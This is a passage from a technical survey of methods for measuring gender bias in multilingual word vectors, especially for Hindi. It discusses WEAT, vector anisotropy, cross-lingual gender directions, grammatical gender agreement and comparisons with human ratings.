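In *Global Voices, Local Biases*, Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of these methods that includes Hindi. They translated WEAT word lists into 24 languages, had native speakers correct the translations, and compared ten ways of getting the vectors. Eight of these combined one of four sources (the input level, the second-to-last layer, the last layer, or the average of all layers) with one of two ways of handling a word's pieces (averaging them or keeping the first). The other two used the start marker's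 vector and fastText.

Mukherjee and colleagues ranked the methods by "sensitivity", which they defined as the variance of the cosine distances between all pairs of words in a list. The input level had the highest sensitivity, closely followed by fastText and then by the average of all layers with averaged pieces. The start marker usually scored very low. Because they wanted contextual vectors, they used the average of all layers for their main results.

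Sensitivity is a weak basis for choosing a method, because it measures how spread out the vectors are, not whether they are right. Vectors can be spread out for irrelevant reasons. At the input level, for instance, two words that happen to share a piece will be close together and other words far apart. The last layer with averaged pieces was among the four most sensitive methods, but when Vulić and colleagues tested methods against human ratings, the last layer was one of the worst.

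The comparison does show that the choice can change a conclusion about gender. One test measured whether insults and words for disability lie closer to words for women or to words for men. In Chinese, the association was significant when only the first piece of each word was kept, but not when the pieces were averaged.

For a closer look at India, they studied Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Punjabi, Telugu, Urdu and English, using lists modelled on those of Malik and colleagues. The main model was DistilmBERT, a smaller version of mBERT. Two gender results were statistically significant:

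| Language | Test | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | gendered words and words for men and women | 0.824 | 0.040 |
| Urdu | stereotyped adjectives and words for men and women | −1.221 | 0.994 |

The Hindi result may reflect grammar, because it concerns words that carry gender. Malik and colleagues had found an effect of 1.21 for the stereotyped adjectives in Hindi with static vectors, but here those adjectives produced no significant result in Hindi. In Urdu, they produced an effect about as large as 1.21 but in the opposite direction, with the adjectives for women closer to the words for men.

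Hindi and Urdu share their grammar and much of their everyday vocabulary, though they use different scripts. Their speakers are unlikely to hold opposite stereotypes about women. The reversal more likely comes from the model or the word lists, though it could also be chance. Mukherjee and colleagues count a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05 or above 0.95, so about one test in ten would be significant even if there were no associations. They themselves call WEAT an inconsistent measure.

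The comparison also included an earlier IndicBERT, released in 2020 and trained on 12 Indian languages. It tended to show the smallest effects of the models tested. We can't infer much from this about IndicBERT v2, which has a different vocabulary and was trained on far more text.

### Why the vectors crowd together

Word vectors from encoders tend to point in roughly the same direction. If they pointed equally in all directions, two random ones would have a cosine of about zero. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, measured the average cosine between random words in mBERT's last layer. It was between 0.24 and 0.27 in all six languages they tested, which included English, Arabic and Swahili but not Hindi. In the English-only BERT it was 0.34.

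The usual explanation, from research on text-generating models, is that the training task causes the crowding. To fill a blank, the model compares the blank's vector with the vector of every piece in its vocabulary. Training then moves the correct piece's vector towards the blank's vector and moves all the others away from it. A rare piece is almost never correct, so nearly every training step pushes its vector away from the region where the blanks' vectors lie. The vectors of rare pieces are all pushed in the same direction and end up close together. This explains the crowding in the vocabulary vectors better than the crowding in the upper layers, where the causes are less clear.

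In some models, a few of the numbers in each vector are also much larger than the rest. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that one of English BERT's 768 positions was responsible for about 39% of the average cosine. mBERT doesn't have this problem, since no position contributed more than about 4% in any of the six languages. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) reviews research that found such positions in XLM-R, another widely used multilingual encoder. Neither paper tested IndicBERT v2.

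Nobody knows exactly why these large numbers arise. They seem useful, since the model's performance falls when researchers set them to zero. One theory is that they come from the part of the model that encodes word order. Rajaee and Pilehvar point out that mBERT has the same part without the large numbers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### What crowding does to the gender score

Suppose that every vector consists of a common part c, which is the same for all words, and a part u that belongs to the word. The vector of an adjective is then w = c + u. The vectors for "man" and "woman" also contain c, but it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the gender direction m − f is unaffected. The score becomes

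w · (m − f) = u · (m − f) + c · (m − f)

The last term doesn't depend on the adjective, so it raises or lowers every score by the same amount. The order of the adjectives stays the same, but a score of zero no longer means that an adjective is neutral.

In the earlier worked example, the gender direction was (0, 1.2, 0) and the adjective (0.6, −0.48, 0.64) scored −0.576. Adding a common part of (3, 0.5, 1) to every vector changes the adjective to (3.6, 0.02, 1.64) and its score to 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.024. Every adjective's score rises by the same 0.6. This adjective's score moves from clearly female to slightly male, although its position relative to the other words is unchanged.

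The common part in mBERT is large. If all vectors have length one, the average cosine between random pairs equals the squared length of their average vector. An average cosine of 0.25 therefore means that the common part is half as long as a word vector. Its effect on the scores depends on its angle to the gender direction, and is zero if the two are perpendicular.

Min-max scaling and standard scores both remove the shift, because they subtract the lowest score or the mean, which has shifted by the same amount as every other score. So if Hada and colleagues normalised their scores in either way, the common part didn't affect which adjectives they selected. It does affect a count of the adjectives that score below zero. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average vector of a large sample of words before scoring, but zero then means "as female as the average word in the sample",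 which may not be neutral either.

The common part can change how adjectives rank on the cosine difference, because this measure also divides by the length of the adjective's vector. For example, the common part might add 0.6 to the scores of two adjectives, moving A from −0.2 to 0.4 and B from −0.3 to 0.3. B is still more female than A. But if A's vector has a length of 4 and B's a length of 2, dividing by length gives 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, and A becomes the more female. The dot product is therefore safer for crowded vectors.

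This assumes that the common part is the same for every word, which is only roughly true. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that words of similar frequency cluster together in mBERT, with rare words near the origin and frequent ones further out. Vectors near the origin are short, so their dot products are small. A frequent adjective could therefore reach the female end of a list more easily than a rare one with the same gender association. The number of pieces a word is split into might have a similar effect. It would be sensible to check whether the scores correlate with word frequency before interpreting a ranking.

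The common part can also differ between languages, so a score of zero in Hindi needn't correspond to a score of zero in Bengali. Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the dominant directions from mBERT's vectors and tested how well the vectors predicted human ratings of sentence similarity. Removing directions computed from Arabic raised the correlation with the Arabic ratings from 52% to 64%, but removing directions computed from English raised it only to 53%.

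### One gender direction for several languages

If mBERT represented gender the same way in every language, researchers could compute the gender direction from English words and use it to score Hindi adjectives. This would avoid the double meaning of *aadmi*. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) tested how much of its representation of gender is shared between English, French and Spanish.

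One study used short online biographies, about 256,000 in English and more than 40,000 in each of the other languages. For each biography, it averaged the vectors of all the word pieces in mBERT's last layer, then trained a linear classifier to predict from that average whether the person was a man or a woman.

A classifier trained on English biographies was 99.27% accurate on other English biographies. The French classifier, applied to English without any adjustment, was 98.10% accurate, and the Spanish one 97.29%. Always guessing "man" would have been right 53.71% of the time. In the other directions too, classifiers trained on a different language were almost as accurate as the one trained on the language being tested. On Spanish biographies, for example, the English classifier was 84.04% accurate and the Spanish one 85.97%.

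This looks like strong evidence for a common gender direction. But Gonen and colleagues then tried to remove gender from the vectors. They trained a classifier to predict gender, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this on what remained, for 100 rounds in total. They then trained new classifiers to see whether any gender information was left. The table gives the accuracy of these new classifiers in per cent.

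| Biographies | Before removal | English directions removed | French directions removed | Spanish directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| French | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 |

Removing a language's own directions brought accuracy down to the level of guessing. Removing another language's directions had almost no effect.

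The two results are compatible if the languages share only some gender directions, because one shared direction is enough for prediction but removal works only if all of them are shared. Suppose English biographies express gender along directions A and B, and Spanish ones along A and C. A Spanish classifier that relies on A will also work in English. But deleting A and C from the English vectors leaves B, which a new classifier can use instead.

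Gonen and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the 100 English directions with the 100 French ones. The cosine between the first English direction and the first French one was 0.777. It was 0.597 for the second pair and 0.453 for the third. Across all possible pairs, the average absolute cosine was 0.037, barely more than the roughly 0.029 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions. The strongest gender directions are therefore similar in the two languages, and the weaker ones are specific to each.

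It is uncertain how much of this applies to Hindi adjectives. Gonen and colleagues tested no Indian language because they had no suitable biographies, although Bansal and colleagues had studied debiasing in three Indian languages in 2021. The biographies also state people's gender openly, through names and pronouns, so a direction that picks up "she" in a paragraph won't necessarily pick up the weak gender association of an adjective that applies to both sexes. Even the best-matched directions, at 0.777, are far from identical, so words with weak associations could change from male to female or the reverse, as they did between seed pairs in English.

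Larger and newer models show a similar pattern. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) predicted people's professions from their biographies and measured how much more often the prediction was correct for one gender than for the other. The table gives this gap in percentage points before and after removing gender directions computed from English alone, for one of the removal methods tested.

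| | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 15.4 → 13.5 | 27.6 → 23.1 | 22.8 → 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7 → 13.0 | 26.8 → 27.0 | 25.0 → 25.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 → 12.7 | 23.3 → 23.6 | 23.1 → 21.7 |

In Llama, removing the English directions did nothing for German or French. It hardly helped in English either, so part of the failure is due to the method rather than the transfer between languages. Shao and colleagues got better results by computing directions from every combination of the available languages and removing those directions one after another. This also worked for languages they had left out of the calculation, which is consistent with a partly shared representation.

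*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found more sharing between languages, but for grammatical gender. It broke down the internal vectors of two text-generating models, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, into many features. For most grammatical concepts, several features were active in nearly all the languages that express the concept. When the paper switched off only these shared features, the accuracy of classifiers for the concepts dropped almost to chance. The biographies gave the opposite result, possibly because this experiment selected features that several languages shared, while Gonen and colleagues took whatever directions worked in a single language.

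Schröter and Basirat found that in mBERT, grammatical gender transfers best between languages with similar gender categories, and that belonging to the same language family matters less. Hindi has the same two categories as French and Spanish, masculine and feminine. A gender direction borrowed from either language could therefore carry grammatical gender into the scores of Hindi adjectives. A direction from English, where nouns have no grammatical gender, should carry less.

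Among these studies, only *What an Elegant Bridge* (2024) tests transfer to Hindi, and it does so without word vectors. A language model wrote adjectives to describe nouns in ten languages. The researchers translated the adjectives into English and trained a classifier to guess each noun's grammatical gender from them. The classifier was right about Hindi nouns 54.3% of the time when trained on Hindi, and 48.8% of the time, no better than chance, when trained on the other nine languages.

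## Grammatical gender in Hindi and its effect on the score

*What an Elegant Bridge* translated its adjectives into English because in some languages adjectives change their endings to match the noun, which would have revealed the noun's gender. Hindi is one of these languages. A good house is *achha ghar* because *ghar* is masculine, and a good book is *achhi kitaab* because *kitaab* is feminine. This change, called agreement, affects most Hindi adjectives whose masculine form ends in -a, including the words for "big", "small", "bad" and "sweet". Others, such as *sundar* ("beautiful") and *gharelu* ("domestic"), are invariable, meaning they have one form for both genders.

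### How agreement gets into a word vector

Grammatical gender is mostly arbitrary for things. The Hindi words for "river", "electricity" and "shirt" are feminine, and those for "flower" and "lock" are masculine. Speakers disagree on the gender of some nouns. Malik and colleagues mention *dahi* ("yogurt"), which is feminine in western dialects and masculine in eastern ones.

Other words agree with the noun too. "Was" is *tha* or *thi*, and the possessive marker is *ka* before a masculine noun and *ki* before a feminine one. "The river was big" is *nadi badi thi*, and "the woman was good" is *aurat acchhi thi*. A model learns the vectors for *acchhi* and *aurat* ("woman") partly from the same neighbouring words, such as *thi* and *ki*, so the two vectors can end up similar even if the text never describes a woman as good.

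Grammatical gender can affect a word's score as much as a well-known stereotype does. In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) scored Italian words on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", with negative scores indicating a female association. The feminine noun *zuppa* ("soup") scored −0.079, and the masculine noun *secolo* ("century") scored 0.073. In English vectors trained in the same way, "nurse" scored −0.10 and "manager" 0.06.

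Grammatical gender also affects the scores of invariable adjectives, because the words around them still agree with the noun. In *gharelu hinsa* ("domestic violence"), the noun *hinsa* is feminine. Reports of domestic violence therefore surround *gharelu* with feminine verbs and possessive markers, which moves its vector towards "woman" regardless of who the victims are. *Gharelu bazaar* ("domestic market") has the opposite effect because *bazaar* is masculine.

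In contextual models, the ending can also change what a sentence means. *Vah gharelu hai* can mean "he is domestic" or "she is domestic", but *vah acchhi hai*, when said of a person, can only mean "she is good". A researcher who puts both adjectives into this template compares a sentence about a woman with one that could be about a man or a woman. If *acchhi* then scores as more female, the score correctly reflects the grammar.

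### How the choice of forms changes the list

Suppose that an adjective's score is the sum of a part that comes from its meaning and a part that comes from agreement. The agreement part is +0.08 for a masculine form, −0.08 for a feminine form and zero for an invariable adjective. The figure of 0.08 is roughly what the Italian nouns suggest, and the other numbers are invented:

| Adjective | Part from meaning | Score of masculine form | Score of feminine form |
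|---|---|---|---|
| *gharelu* (domestic) | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| *meetha*, *meethi* (sweet) | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.13 |
| *sundar* (beautiful) | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| *kamzor* (weak) | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| *chota*, *choti* (small) | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.09 |
| *neela*, *neeli* (blue) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| *bada*, *badi* (big) | +0.03 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| *veer* (brave) | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

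By meaning alone, the three most female adjectives are "domestic", "sweet" and "beautiful". None of the four possible lists puts these three at the top:

| Forms in the list | Three most female | Below 0.2 after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine and invariable | domestic, beautiful, weak | domestic, beautiful |
| Feminine and invariable | sweet, small, blue | sweet |
| All forms | sweet, small, blue | sweet, small |
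| Invariable only | domestic, beautiful, weak | domestic |

If the list uses feminine forms, "blue" ranks as more female than "domestic", although nobody in this example thinks of blue as a womanly quality. Using the masculine forms that dictionaries give prevents "sweet" from ranking at the female end.

Because min-max scaling depends on the whole list, the choice of forms can also affect adjectives that have the same form for both genders. "Beautiful" passes the threshold only in the list with masculine forms, where the high score of masculine "big" widens the range. The same could have happened with the 684 Hindi adjectives that Hada and colleagues scored and normalised.

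### Evidence from European languages

In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) compared the effect of grammar with that of a familiar stereotype, the association of men with careers and women with family. They used film and television subtitles that exist in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, with about 5,700 documents in each language. German and Spanish have separate masculine and feminine nouns, Dutch has merged the two into a single class, and English has neither. For each language, they trained ten sets of word2vec vectors and averaged their WEAT results.

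To measure the effect of grammar, researchers chose nouns that have opposite genders in German and Spanish. The word for "sun" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, and the word for "moon" is the reverse. The vector for "moon" should lean female in both languages if people think of the moon as womanly, but male in German and female in Spanish if grammar is responsible.

The association followed grammatical gender in German and Spanish, with an effect size of 1.9 in both languages, close to the maximum of 2. The career–family stereotype had an effect size of 1.6 in English and 1.0 in Dutch, but was not statistically significant in German (0.85) or Spanish. When McCurdy and Serbetçi compared career words with family words of the same grammatical gender, the stereotype disappeared among masculine nouns but was significant among feminine nouns in German, with an effect size of 1.1.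 Each list had only five nouns, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

They then repeated the test on lemmatized text, in which a program had replaced each word with its dictionary form. In Hindi, this would turn both *acchhi* and *achha* into *achha*. The WEAT test statistic for the grammatical association fell from 2.62 in German and 2.38 in Spanish to below 0.2 in both, which strongly suggests that the word forms around the nouns had caused the association. However, the career–family association also weakened in English, which has no grammatical gender. For English and Dutch, the procedure had replaced "she" with "he", so it deleted information about women along with the grammar.

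The subtitles contained fewer than three million words per language, which is very little for training word vectors. Very frequent words such as articles may therefore have had an unusually strong influence. Gonen and colleagues found a smaller effect in Wikipedia text, which included 463 million words of Italian. Pairs of Italian nouns with the same gender had an average cosine similarity of 0.442, compared with 0.385 for pairs with different genders. The English translations of these pairs averaged 0.424 and 0.415, so meaning explains only a small part of the gap.

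### Separating the two kinds of gender

In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effects of grammar and meaning by computing two directions. The semantic direction starts from pairs such as "man" and "woman", as in English. For the grammatical direction, they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction along which two groups differ most clearly. When tested on nouns not used to fit it, this direction predicted gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

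The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so they overlap but are far from identical. To remove the overlap, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the grammatical part from the original gender direction:

d_s = d − (d · d_g) d_g

Here d is the original gender direction, d_g is the grammatical direction scaled to length one, and d_s is the corrected semantic direction. If d also has length one, d · d_g is 0.389, and an adjective with vector w gets the score

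w · d_s = w · d − 0.389 × (w · d_g)

Suppose both directions point towards the masculine side. A feminine form that scores −0.10 on d and −0.20 on d_g gets a corrected score of −0.10 + 0.078 = −0.022. An invariable adjective that scores −0.06 on d and −0.02 on d_g gets −0.052. The correction reverses their order, so the invariable adjective now scores as the more female of the two.

On the corrected direction, Spanish nouns for things, such as "map" and "spoon", lay close to zero. Male and female forms of occupations were still on opposite sides, as they should be, because *enfermero* is a male nurse and *enfermera* a female one. Zhou and colleagues therefore didn't count the distance between the two forms as bias. They asked instead whether both forms were equally far from neutral:

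bias = | |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |

where s is the WEAT score for a single word. They added up the scores of the masculine forms and of the feminine forms before comparing them. The difference was 3.69 for 58 occupations in Spanish and 2.34 for 23 in French, or about 0.06 and 0.10 per occupation. Both were statistically significant. Moving the two forms of each occupation to equal distances from zero reduced the totals to 0.31 and 0.24, which is unsurprising, since the procedure aims at exactly this.

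A comparison with English is better evidence that a stereotype remains after accounting for grammar. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between occupations' signed bias scores in Spanish and English, and "nurse" leaned female in both languages. Since English has no grammatical gender, grammar is unlikely to have produced this agreement.

### Hindi and Marathi

Malik and colleagues tested grammatical gender and stereotypes separately, using different word lists for each. Each test measured how strongly two lists were associated with the same eight words for men and eight for women in Hindi GloVe vectors.

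| Lists compared | Example | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Male and female titles | *adhyapak*, *adhyapika* (teacher) | 1.92 |
| Masculine and feminine verbs | *gaya*, *gayi* (went) | 1.87 |
| Masculine and feminine adjectives | *neela*, *neeli* (blue) | 1.70 |
| Stereotyped adjectives | *veer* (brave), *gharelu* (domestic) | 1.21 |
| Masculine and feminine things | *taala* (lock), *almaari* (cupboard) | 1.14 |

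The test of masculine and feminine adjectives uses the two forms of the same nine words, including "blue", "long" and "first", so stereotypes about women can hardly explain its result. The masculine and feminine forms still separate more cleanly than the stereotyped adjectives do. GloVe doesn't use the spelling of words, so the separation has to come from the surrounding text, not from the endings themselves.

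None of the 14 words in the stereotyped lists changes its form for gender, so the value of 1.21 doesn't come from adjective endings. It could still come partly from the nouns these words describe. One of the female-stereotyped words, *sharm*, is a feminine noun meaning "shame" or "modesty".

Another of their tests gives stronger evidence of a stereotype. Science words were closer than arts words to words for men, with an effect size of 1.13. Each list has eight words, only two of which are feminine nouns ("technology" and "laboratory" for science, "poetry" and "art" for the arts). Because the lists are almost evenly matched in grammatical gender, agreement is unlikely to explain the difference.

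Malik and colleagues also ran the tests on ELMo, an early contextual model, by putting the words into short template sentences. The effect size was 1.37 for the stereotyped adjectives, 1.78 for masculine and feminine adjectives, and 1.77 for words that name things. Contextual vectors therefore don't avoid the problem, and it may be worse for words that name things.

They then applied the formula from Zhou and colleagues to Hindi. They removed the gender direction from the GloVe vectors, first in its original form and then after subtracting from it the directions for gendered verbs and adjectives.

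| Test | Before removal | Original direction removed | Corrected direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped adjectives | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Science and arts | 1.13 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Masculine and feminine adjectives | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Masculine and feminine verbs | 1.87 | 1.79 | 1.85 |

Removing the corrected direction weakened the stereotypes and left the grammar intact, so stereotypes and grammar are at least partly separable in Hindi. But removing the original direction also left the grammar almost intact, so the correction made little difference. Malik and colleagues used the corrected direction only to remove bias, not to score individual adjectives.

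Kirtane and Anand made a similar distinction for occupations. They compiled 166 occupations in each of Hindi and Marathi, had five native speakers check them, and separated those with a single form from those with a masculine and a feminine form. For single-form occupations, they used the standard Embedding Coherence Test, which ranks the same words once by similarity to men's words and once by similarity to women's words. For the others, they ranked the masculine forms by similarity to men's words and the feminine forms by similarity to women's words. If "male writer" is about as close to "man" as "female writer" is to "woman", the two rankings should match. The table gives the correlation between the rankings in per cent, where 100 means no bias.

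| | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|
| Single form | 86.0 | 51.4 |
| Single form, gender direction removed | 95.6 | 60.6 |
| Two forms | 69.0 | 42.5 |
| Two forms, gender direction removed | 71.4 | 21.5 |

We can't conclude that either Hindi or Marathi is more biased than the other. Marathi looks more biased here, but by Relative Norm Distance, Hindi's single-form occupations had a bias of 40.4% and Marathi's only 3.1%.

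Removing the gender direction helped with single-form occupations but hardly changed the Hindi pairs, and it made the Marathi pairs worse. Kirtane and Anand suspect that the removal damages words that are gendered by definition, such as "king" and "grandfather". They therefore removed the direction and then added the average of the seed words to every vector. This raised the Hindi correlations to 99.7% for single forms and 90.4% for pairs. Part of the gain may be artificial, since adding the same vector to every word makes all the words more alike, including those for men and women.

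### Bengali as a comparison

Bengali has different words for a male teacher, *shikkhok*, and a female one, *shikkhika*, but its verbs and adjectives don't change to match them. The exceptions are a few adjectives borrowed from Sanskrit that have a separate form for women, such as *sundari* for "beautiful". If these are left out, a female lean in a Bengali adjective's vector must come from something other than agreement, such as a stereotype, the topics the adjective appears in, or a fault in the vectors.

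In *Assessing Gender Bias of Pretrained Bangla Language Models in STEM and SHAPE*, Arnob, Mahmud and Wasi (2025) tested 11 models of Bengali (Bangla). They compared 47 words for science and technology professions with 73 for professions in the humanities, arts and social sciences, using 57 words for men and 56 for women. A positive effect size means the science professions are closer to the words for men. The effect sizes ranged from −0.80 to 0.24, and no p-value was below 0.05, although in the abstract they report "significant gender bias" in several models.

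The p-values need careful interpretation because the test checks only for the expected stereotype. The model with an effect size of −0.80 had a p-value of 1.00, so almost every random reshuffling of the words gave a higher value. This model therefore links women with science more strongly than chance would explain. Two other models had negative effects with p-values of 0.98 and 1.00.

The test may be comparing rare words with less rare ones, so it is weak evidence that Bengali speakers have the opposite stereotype. Many of the professions are English words in Bengali spelling, like "pharmacist" and "physiologist", and they are rare in Bengali text. Only two of the 47 science professions (4.25%) occur in the text used to train BanglaBERT, one of the best-known models, compared with about 27% of the other professions. Arnob and colleagues found that BanglaBERT's vectors for the missing words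 lay far from those for words in its training text.

The absence of the expected stereotype in Bengali could mean that grammar produces most of the association in Hindi, or that the Bengali vectors are too poor to show anything. It would be more useful to compare scores from the same encoder for common adjectives that exist in both languages, such as *sundar*.

English adjectives also don't change to agree with nouns. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) used IndicSBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, to compare words for men and women with sentences containing gender-associated adjectives and verbs. The effect size was 0.93 in Hindi and 0.94 in English. Strong associations can evidently arise without grammatical gender, though grammar may still contribute to the effect in Hindi.

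### What the corrections throw away

Scoring only invariable adjectives is the simplest correction and works with any model. However, it excludes many of the most common adjectives, including the words for "good", "bad", "big" and "small". The remaining list is also more formal, because many of Hindi's invariable adjectives come from Sanskrit or Persian.

It doesn't remove the influence of the nouns that an adjective describes, as in *gharelu hinsa*. This influence would be systematic if people chose different adjectives for grammatically masculine and feminine nouns. A well-known experiment suggested that they do. German speakers, for whom "bridge" is feminine, tended to call bridges elegant, while Spanish speakers, for whom it is masculine, tended to call them sturdy. Several later studies failed to replicate the result. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) adds that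 studies of written text that found a link between nouns' gender and their adjectives had not controlled for the nouns' meanings. In *What an Elegant Bridge*, adjectives predicted the gender of Hindi nouns only slightly better than chance, so any such effect in Hindi is probably small.

Averaging the scores of the masculine and feminine forms, such as *achha* and *acchhi*, keeps common adjectives in the measurement. When the masculine form scores positive and the feminine form negative, the size of this average is exactly half the bias given by Zhou and colleagues' formula for a pair of nouns. In the invented example above, "sweet" gets the correct score, (0.03 − 0.13) / 2 = −0.05.

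Averaging the two forms works in the example because it assumes that agreement shifts both by the same amount. Real forms are less symmetrical. The feminine *acchhi* is both singular and plural, while the masculine has *achha* for the singular and *achhe* for the plural, so a static model splits the masculine uses between two vectors. *Achha* is also an interjection meaning "OK" or "I see". If Hindi adjectives were as asymmetrical as the Spanish occupation words, the average could be off by about 0.03, more than half of the standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues found for English words. The average also hides any real difference in use, such as when writers use the feminine form of "small" mainly for girls and the masculine form mainly for objects.

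**Lemmatizing the text** removes agreement from the neighbouring words as well, but it is hard to do thoroughly. In Italian, Gonen and colleagues found that lemmatizing the surrounding words removed only 12.5% of the gap between same-gender and different-gender nouns, measured relative to English. This was partly because the software assigned different dictionary forms to the masculine and feminine versions of some very common words. Correcting these by hand raised the figure to 68.75%, and changing all the surrounding words to their feminine forms raised it to 91.67%. In German, lemmatizing with similar care removed the whole gap.

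Lemmatizing would remove particularly important information in Hindi. In *vah sundar thi* ("she was beautiful"), only the verb shows that the sentence is about a woman. Replacing *thi* and *tha* with a single form would delete this evidence, which is needed to study stereotypes. Lemmatizing also requires training new vectors. Feeding lemmatized Hindi into mBERT or IndicBERT v2 would give them ungrammatical sentences unlike their training data.

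Subtracting the grammatical direction needs no retraining and keeps every adjective. But words for women are also feminine nouns, so the subtraction also removes some real information about gender. Xiao and Li measured this loss in mBERT. With template sentences, removing the grammatical direction eliminated 98% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things in Spanish, but also 22% of the gap between male and female forms of occupations. In French, the figures were 97% and 23%.

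The result also depends on how one estimates the direction. Xiao and Li got the best results by subtracting the average vector of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns. Averaged over their models and settings, this method removed 93% of the gap for things, while linear discriminant analysis, which Zhou and colleagues had used for static vectors, removed only 44%. Xiao and Li also left out nouns for people. Zhou and colleagues included "woman", which makes it more likely that removing the direction removes meaning along with grammar.

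Subtracting a single gender direction doesn't remove all of the grammatical gender from word vectors. When Gonen and colleagues did this to Italian vectors, every inanimate noun scored zero, but nouns of the same gender were still closer to each other than to nouns of the other gender, and that gap had shrunk by only 17%. For Hindi adjectives in mBERT or IndicBERT v2, the safest approach is probably to rank the invariable ones with and without the subtraction, and to trust a female lean only if it appears in both rankings.

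## How the scores compare with human ratings and with word use in text

Even after every correction for grammar, an adjective's score could still disagree with how speakers see the word. Researchers can check this by asking people how feminine or masculine each adjective seems and comparing the answers with the scores. Jiao and Luo did this for their 466 Chinese adjectives. Their test is easier to interpret than one in Hindi would be, because Chinese has no grammatical gender and so gender agreement can't distort the scores.

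### Ratings of Chinese adjectives

The ratings come from a 2020 study by Zhu and Liu. Six linguists chose adjectives that can describe people, and 116 respondents, balanced by gender, rated each one from 1 (associated with women) to 5 (associated with men). "Decorous" averaged 1.59, "cute" 2.26, "selfless" 3.00 and "powerful" 4.44. Of the adjectives, 304 averaged above 3, 153 below 3, and nine exactly 3.

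Jiao and Luo trained two sets of static vectors on 375 million words of online news. One set used CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. The other used CWE, which also learns a vector for each Chinese character and mixes it into the vectors of words containing that character. Characters can carry information about gender. For example, the word for "demure" combines a character meaning "quiet" with one for a kind of refinement that people usually attribute to women.

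The table gives the correlation between the ratings and the gender scores.

| | CBOW | CWE |
|---|---|---|
| All 466 adjectives | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| 153 rated female | 0.673 | 0.628 |
| 304 rated male | 0.036 | 0.020 |

A correlation of 0.5 means that the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. But this overall figure is misleading, because the scores predict the ratings quite well for adjectives that people associate with women and not at all for those they associate with men.

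Jiao and Luo suggest that the language has changed faster than people's impressions of it. Zhu and Liu found that some Chinese adjectives once used for men have become neutral in writing. Online news would reflect the new usage, while respondents might still base their ratings on the old usage. Jiao and Luo also suspect that people play down their stereotypes when asked about them, since most ratings fall between 2.5 and 3.5.

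To support their explanation, they write that only a third of the male-rated adjectives score as male. This can't be right, given their own counts. Of the 466 adjectives, 304 are rated male and 162 aren't. With CBOW, 283 adjectives score as male, so at least 121 of them must be male-rated, which is 40% of the 304. With CWE, the minimum is 154, or 51%.

The true figures must be higher, because Jiao and Luo also report that most female-rated adjectives score as female. If at least 77 of the 153 female-rated adjectives do, then at least 198 male-rated adjectives (65%) score as male with CBOW, and 231 (76%) with CWE. So the scores usually put male-rated adjectives on the male side, but fail to rank them.

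A narrow range of ratings could explain part of the failure. If nearly all the male-rated adjectives have ratings just above 3, there are few differences for the scores to match. When the relation between two measures is a straight line, the correlation r in the full list shrinks in a subgroup to

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the ratings in the subgroup divided by that in the full list. If the male-rated adjectives vary half as much as the full list, 0.489 falls to 0.27. If they vary a third as much, it falls to 0.18. With 304 adjectives, a correlation of 0.036 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.15, so even a third of the original spread would not be narrow enough. A narrow range also can't explain why the correlation among female-rated adjectives is higher than in the full list. The relation is probably steep on the female side and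 nearly flat on the male side.

The seed words may explain this. In written Chinese, the character for "he" can also refer to a person whose sex is unknown, while the one for "she" refers only to women. An adjective similar to "he" may therefore just describe people in general, whereas similarity to "she" suggests an association with women. Hindi *aadmi*, which can mean "man" or "person", could have the same effect. In that case, a Hindi score would rank female-leaning adjectives more accurately than male-leaning ones.

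### Other models, and the lack of a Hindi test

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CORGI-PM*, compared the same ratings with scores from several other Chinese models, including the encoders ERNIE, BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet, and static vectors trained on a mixture of texts. They correlated the scores with the ratings, and also compared only the signs to check whether a model's score and the respondents' rating linked an adjective to the same gender.

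They found noticeable gender bias in ERNIE and in the static vectors, and attribute it to the training text, which included literature, forums and social media. The other encoders were trained on Wikipedia, other encyclopedias, news and question-and-answer sites. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in design, and an encoder's scores can change with the choice of layer or context even when the training text is the same.

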